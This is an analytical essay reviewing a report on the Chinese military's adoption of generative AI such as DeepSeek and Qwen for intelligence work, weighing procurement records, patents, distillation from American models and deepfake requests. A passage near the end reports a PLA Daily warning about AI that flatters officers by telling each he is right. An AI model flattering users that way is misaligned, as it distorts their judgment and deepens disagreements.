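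TRS says several times that it adopted DeepSeek in April 2024. That is early, eight months before V3, but possible, since DeepSeek had released its first language models in November 2023. But where TRS reports test results, it names other models as the basis of its own. The 34-billion-parameter Tuotian is fine-tuned from Yi-34B, a model from the Chinese start-up 01.AI, and the versions with 14 and 72 billion parameters are fine-tuned from Qwen2.5. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, so TRS was still building on a competitor's models at least five months after it had supposedly adopted DeepSeek. None of its comparisons includes a Tuotian model based on DeepSeek.

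"Tuotian" therefore seems to be a brand that covers several models. TRS advertises a machine, made with Huawei, that contains Tuotian and DeepSeek as "dual engines", which would be an odd description if one were simply built on the other. The report came out in April 2025, when investors were eager for Chinese companies connected to DeepSeek, so TRS had good reason to stress an early connection.

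It is unclear which base model the OSINT version uses. TRS mentions DeepSeek when it describes its products for police, banks, newspapers and the monitoring of public opinion, but not when it describes the OSINT model. In January 2024, three months before the date it gives for DeepSeek, TRS had registered the copyright for a large-model platform that compiles intelligence. Some military customers could therefore have received a tool unrelated to DeepSeek. In March 2025 the company announced that it had integrated R1 into Tuotian, and it appears to have used R1 for a model that simulates international crises and joint operations. The link to DeepSeek is much clearer for the simulation model, but Haver names no customer for it.

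The claim about customers is more solid, because TRS is a listed company and would take a considerable risk by inventing customers such as NUDT and the National Defense University. TRS writes that the OSINT model has "successfully landed" with them, a phrase it uses for finished projects, and it describes some of its other products as being in trials. The "defence departments" could be anything from an intelligence bureau to an office in the arms industry.

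A university's use of the model is weak evidence of what intelligence units do. Officers at the National Defense University study strategy and could use the model to find reading for a seminar. NUDT's researchers design such systems, as their patent applications show, and might want a commercial product to compare with their own. But NUDT also trains intelligence officers at a college in Nanjing, so some of its staff may use the model much as an analyst would. TRS does not say which part of NUDT has the model.

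We could give each of three claims an 80 per cent chance of being true: that PLA customers received the OSINT model, that their version ran on DeepSeek, and that they used it for intelligence. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true would be about 51 per cent, just below the range for "likely". An 80 per cent chance is generous for the DeepSeek claim, given what TRS says about Yi and Qwen.

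Haver's conclusion may still be correct, for a simpler reason than hers. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models for free, and military buyers were asking for them throughout spring 2025, so it would be surprising if no PLA intelligence office had tried one.

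## How was the report received, and what has later evidence shown?

*Artificial Eyes* received short news summaries and little public debate. Apostol (2025), in *PLA's Generative AI Expansion in Chinese Military Intelligence Raises Global Concerns*, summarised it for the cybersecurity site TechNadu the day after it came out. Apostol covers most of Haver's main points, including the risks from biased training data and planted fakes, but is more definite about DeepSeek, writing that a defence contractor had "confirmed" the use of a DeepSeek-based OSINT model. Haver had presented the statement from the contractor, TRS, as a company's claim about its own product.

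The same day, a headline on the *OSINT* page of AI매터스, a Korean AI news site, said China was using ChatGPT and Meta's AI in its military and trying to automate the whole intelligence process. Haver had not found soldiers using OpenAI's or Meta's models, and only one of the patents she describes covers the whole process.

The Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, included *Artificial Eyes* without comment in a list of recent articles, most of them about Chinese technology. Later studies of the same subject did not openly build on it. The Jamestown Foundation's October 2025 article on DeepSeek does not cite it, and neither do any of the 54 endnotes in a February 2026 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). There seems to be no published critique of Haver's methods or findings, but that doesn't mean specialists agree with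 her.

### The DeepSeek figure in the news

The report's count of over 150 references to DeepSeek also appeared in a much bigger story, which Reuters published on 23 June 2025, six days after the report. The Hoover Institution lists the story, by Michael Martina, as *DeepSeek aids China's military and evaded export controls, US official says*. The official told Reuters that procurement records of the PLA and the defence industry referred to DeepSeek more than 150 times, but did not include Haver's caveat about repeats. Reuters could not verify the figure. Some outlets that retold the story misreported the references as purchase contracts. China's Defence Ministry called the Reuters story a smear.

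The official may have taken the number from Haver, or government analysts may have counted the same kind of records themselves. No source shows which. The official's number supports Haver's only if it came from a separate count.

Later searches found fewer documents than Haver did, but the totals are not comparable because the searches cover different periods and Haver also counted the arms industry's records. The Jamestown Foundation searched a PLA platform that publishes around 25,000 notices a day and found dozens, from about six months of 2025, that asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Reuters could not verify all of these tenders. It saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that referred to DeepSeek and only one that referred to Qwen, according to *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, NDTV's reprint of a Reuters story. These findings support Haver's view that DeepSeek had become much more popular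 with military buyers than its Chinese rivals, and they make the ministry's dismissal harder to accept.

### Six possible outcomes

In her outlook, Haver describes six ways the PLA's adoption of generative AI for intelligence could turn out. The outcome depends on how well the technology performs in the PLA's experiments, whether the PLA judges the results accurately, and whether it then applies the technology to suitable tasks.

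| Scenario | Results of the experiments | What the PLA does |
|---|---|---|
| Significant improvements | Overwhelmingly positive | Judges them accurately and applies the technology widely |
| Modest improvements | Mixed | Judges them accurately and limits the technology to tasks it can handle |
| Missed improvements | Mixed | Decides the risks are too great and largely gives up |
| Avoided failures | Overwhelmingly negative | Judges them accurately and largely gives up |
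| Modest failures | Mixed | Misreads some bad results and uses the technology for unsuitable tasks |
| Significant failures | Largely negative | Mistakes them for very good results and applies the technology widely |

Suppose a unit tests a model that summarises foreign news well but sometimes drops the word "not" from a government's statement. Experienced analysts who check the summaries will probably notice the error and keep the model away from diplomatic texts. But if the unit only counts how many words the summaries share with reference answers, as ChatBIT's developers did, it may approve the model for everything.

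Haver gives no probabilities, and the six scenarios are broad enough that almost any future would fit one of them. They are most useful for showing what evidence to look for, namely test results and signs of how the PLA interprets those results. Most later studies have found more requests and purchases rather than evidence of this kind.

### Jamestown on contracts and doubts

The Jamestown Foundation comes closest to showing how PLA researchers judge a model. Some were enthusiastic, including researchers at NUDT who wrote that DeepSeek's design uses about 40 per cent less energy in training than GPT-4-class systems and is equally accurate. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training energy use, so this comparison must rest on an estimate. Defence research institutes found that response times varied, that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and that the tests had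 used too few samples.

According to Jamestown, experts at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy considered DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles and preferred the "more compact" V3, although V3 sometimes proposed over-aggressive target assignments. The two models are the same size, because DeepSeek built R1 on V3. Either Jamestown misstated the academy's view or the academy misunderstood the models.

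Haver's worst scenario requires an organisation that mistakes very bad results for very good ones. The published criticism makes that somewhat less likely, though the error about model size is a reason for caution. But the critics were discussing drones, command and electronic warfare, and their doubts may not reach the people who buy software for intelligence analysts.

Jamestown also has better evidence of purchases than Haver. It found that companies, most of them private, had won PLA contracts for tools that include DeepSeek. One of the biggest winners, Shanxi 100 Trust, sells computers based on Huawei's chips and has defence contracts worth tens of millions of renminbi. There is also some evidence of use. A senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, part of a state-owned aircraft maker, said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek for aeronautical research. Police forces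 mostly used it for basic tasks such as drafting documents. PLA writers want DeepSeek used throughout a system that includes command, sensors and intelligence, but Jamestown identifies no intelligence unit that uses it.

### CSET's 9,000 requests

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) is based on more than 9,000 requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The requests cover everything related to AI, including autonomous vehicles and virtual reality, so the total is not a count of generative AI projects. The CSET team translated the requests with a language model, then read a large subset, looking for projects on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting.

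Several requests describe the daily work of an open-source intelligence office:

- One group of buyers wanted to combine news, social media and business data to forecast social unrest and political tensions.
- Others wanted software to synthesise material on foreign laboratories' research, think-tank reports, policy changes and epidemics.
- Buyers asked for translation from English, Ukrainian, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese, among other languages.
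- Some wanted programs that recognise foreign leaders' voices in recordings, or that write weekly and monthly reports automatically.

This is much broader evidence of interest in AI for intelligence than Haver's three cases, though some of the tasks, such as recognising a voice, do not need generative AI. The mention of epidemics suggests that the disease-monitoring tender in *Artificial Eyes* was less unusual than it first appears. Most of the projects had small budgets and many had deadlines of three to six months, so the PLA was probably running experiments, as Haver's scenarios assume. The study by Probasco and colleagues shows what the PLA wanted but not what it received or used, and they say they cannot tell how successfully the PLA is adopting the technology.

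CSET, like Recorded Future, does not publish its source documents. Probasco and colleagues explain that the requests are sensitive and no longer available online, and invite readers with questions to write to them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the two collections overlap. If Haver and CSET read many of the same notices, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The two studies seem to differ about when the PLA became interested in DeepSeek. Haver's earliest document dates from February 2025, but Probasco and colleagues, whose collection ends in December 2024, mention requests for DeepSeek's models. Haver may have missed some early requests, which would make TRS's claim to have adopted DeepSeek in April 2024 a little easier to believe.

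### The House report of November 2026

In April 2026, the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee opened an investigation into why American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models. The committees also looked at Chinese military purchasing records. *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS, describes five of the purchasing notices.

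| Date of notice | What the military wanted | Models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model that could be adapted for local use on an office network | Zhipu's GLM |
| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | Qwen, DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | Models for developing software and AI agents, on a network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |
| 2 July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
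| 10 July 2026 | A model for a cyber range, where staff practise attacks on computer systems | DeepSeek |

All five show interest, but none is clearly for intelligence analysis. The office network and the command system could serve intelligence staff among others. IANS notes that the committees did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) nevertheless opened by claiming that the military was "actively using" such models for cyber training. Some retellings of the DeepSeek figure in 2025 had similarly overstated the evidence.

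The committees' most relevant finding, which comes from outside the purchasing records, is that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's headquarters in Beijing several times, most recently in August 2026. Zhipu makes ChatGLM, which OSRAC's intelligence patent relies on. The committees understood the bureau to be responsible for signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The visitors may have come to buy a model, get help with one or talk about cyber operations, so the visits are evidence of contact between an intelligence unit and a supplier, but not of purchase or use. The committees also received classified briefings and attached a classified annex, so they may know more than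 they published.

### Technology transfer

Haver warned that developers of open-weight models could help China's military without meaning to, and that export controls can do little about a file anyone can download. Proprietary models were also vulnerable, because Chinese users might get access to them anyway or train other models on their outputs. She saw no simple remedy and thought companies and governments would have to work together.

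The evidence for this warning has become stronger. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on the outputs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, based on a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of Jamestown had analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters checked them and found about two dozen more cases linked to the military.

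The most important case in the longer version that AsiaOne (2026) carried concerns Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. In a 2025 paper, its researchers described using GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then training a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could do the same job entirely inside military networks. The researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, yet the journalists describe the code given to GPT-3.5 as sensitive. The researchers may have sent only code that they could safely reveal.

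The paper shows researchers in an intelligence unit using an American model, which is evidence that *Artificial Eyes* did not have. It is much stronger support than the patents or the phrase "OpenAI interface" for Haver's judgment that the PLA had very likely used OpenAI's technology. However, the paper describes research in which the model's task was to summarise code. It does not show that the unit's analysts use a language model to study foreign forces.

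The other examples in AsiaOne are further from military intelligence. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training examples for a program that monitors and moderates social media. Anthropic says it does not offer commercial access to Claude in China. An NUDT team shrank an image-processing model to fit on drones, and AMS researchers did something similar for target recognition in simulated naval operations. Distillation is an ordinary engineering technique and neither account names an American model as the teacher, so the figure of 80 should not be read as 80 cases of copying from OpenAI or Anthropic. Cheung says the researchers are trying to capture the reasoning of Western models as well as their answers. The reasoning would be more valuable, but the two examples with a named American model involve only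 summaries and training examples.

The PLA's direct need for American models has probably fallen. The 2024 patents often mentioned Llama and GPT, while every model in the five notices from the House report is Chinese. The chairmen of the two House committees argue that Chinese models are no longer safely behind American ones in cybersecurity. Restrictions on American open-weight models would now come late for a buyer satisfied with Qwen. American technology can still reach the PLA through distillation and hardware, and Probasco and colleagues found requests for advanced chips designed by Nvidia and AMD.

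### Ideological bias and flattery

Haver also warned about the Communist Party's influence on analysis. Intelligence officers in China reportedly feel pressure to write reports that fit the party's ideology, and a model trained on those reports will very likely reproduce the bias. Developers also have a reason to make their models ideologically safe, because the PLA is then more likely to adopt them. Haver feared that such models would strengthen a reported tendency in China's intelligence services to assume the worst of foreigners, which could lead to overreaction in a crisis.

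In June 2026 *PLA Daily* warned about a different problem, AI that flatters its users. If one officer believes that an American exercise is a bluff and another believes it is preparation for an attack, a flattering model may tell each of them that he is right, making their disagreement worse. An ideologically biased model would tend to give both officers the answer that fits the party's view of America, which would hide their disagreement. The two problems would be hard to tell apart only when an officer already holds the party's view.

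The warning shows that the PLA's newspaper takes the risk of one kind of distorted advice seriously, but it does not show that any intelligence tool the PLA uses has either fault. A party-controlled newspaper can also criticise a model for flattering officers much more easily than for agreeing with the party.

Probasco and colleagues add a reason to worry about either fault. They write that the PLA sees decision-support software partly as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. Officers whose superiors distrust their judgment may find it hard to overrule a machine. The authors recommend that Washington talk to Beijing about responsible use of these systems and reconsider how it sends signals in a crisis, since software may interpret them first.

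### Deception of Western analysts

Finally, Haver advised Western intelligence agencies to prepare for Chinese counterintelligence to use generative AI against them by creating convincing fakes that mislead analysts and make open sources less useful. Her evidence is indirect. PLA writers fear that foreign services will do this to China, and Chinese authorities have already made it harder for foreigners to collect open-source material. Covert Chinese influence networks have also used generative AI in online campaigns. She cites no case of a Chinese agency using generative AI to fool an intelligence analyst.

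She also points to a patent that OSRAC applied for in April 2024 and received a year later. It proposes using Sora, OpenAI's video generator, for "cognitive warfare", or influencing how an opponent thinks and decides. Zhao Yuechen is the first-named inventor on both this patent and OSRAC's intelligence patent. OpenAI demonstrated Sora in February 2024 but did not release it to the public until December, so OSRAC was almost certainly writing about a tool it had only seen in demonstrations. The patent shows that an arms-industry institute was interested in using AI video for this purpose, but it is not evidence that OSRAC made any such video.

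CSET found that the PLA itself had asked for such tools. One buyer wanted an "intelligent deepfake system" that would gather video, audio, pictures and text in at least ten languages into a searchable library. The system would let users replace faces and heads in a video with samples from the library, or generate new scenes with sound. Another buyer wanted four deepfake detection models and three sets of test data. Other requests were for portable deepfake systems in Tibet and systems to use alongside translation loudspeakers and drones that broadcast messages.

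The requests show interest in using deepfakes for propaganda and psychological warfare, and in defending against them. Probasco and colleagues do not report that any buyers wanted to deceive intelligence analysts. The library could be used for that, but a forged technical paper would probably mislead an analyst who studies missiles more easily than a face-swapped video of a politician would. PLA researchers feared this kind of forgery in 2023, and a good language model can write one without video tools.

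Haver's own sources would be an obvious target for forgery, and a false tender would be easy to produce even without AI. Haver reports no forged notices, and a PLA unit that wants real bids has good reason to describe its needs truthfully. But the risk grows as foreign governments pay more attention to these records.
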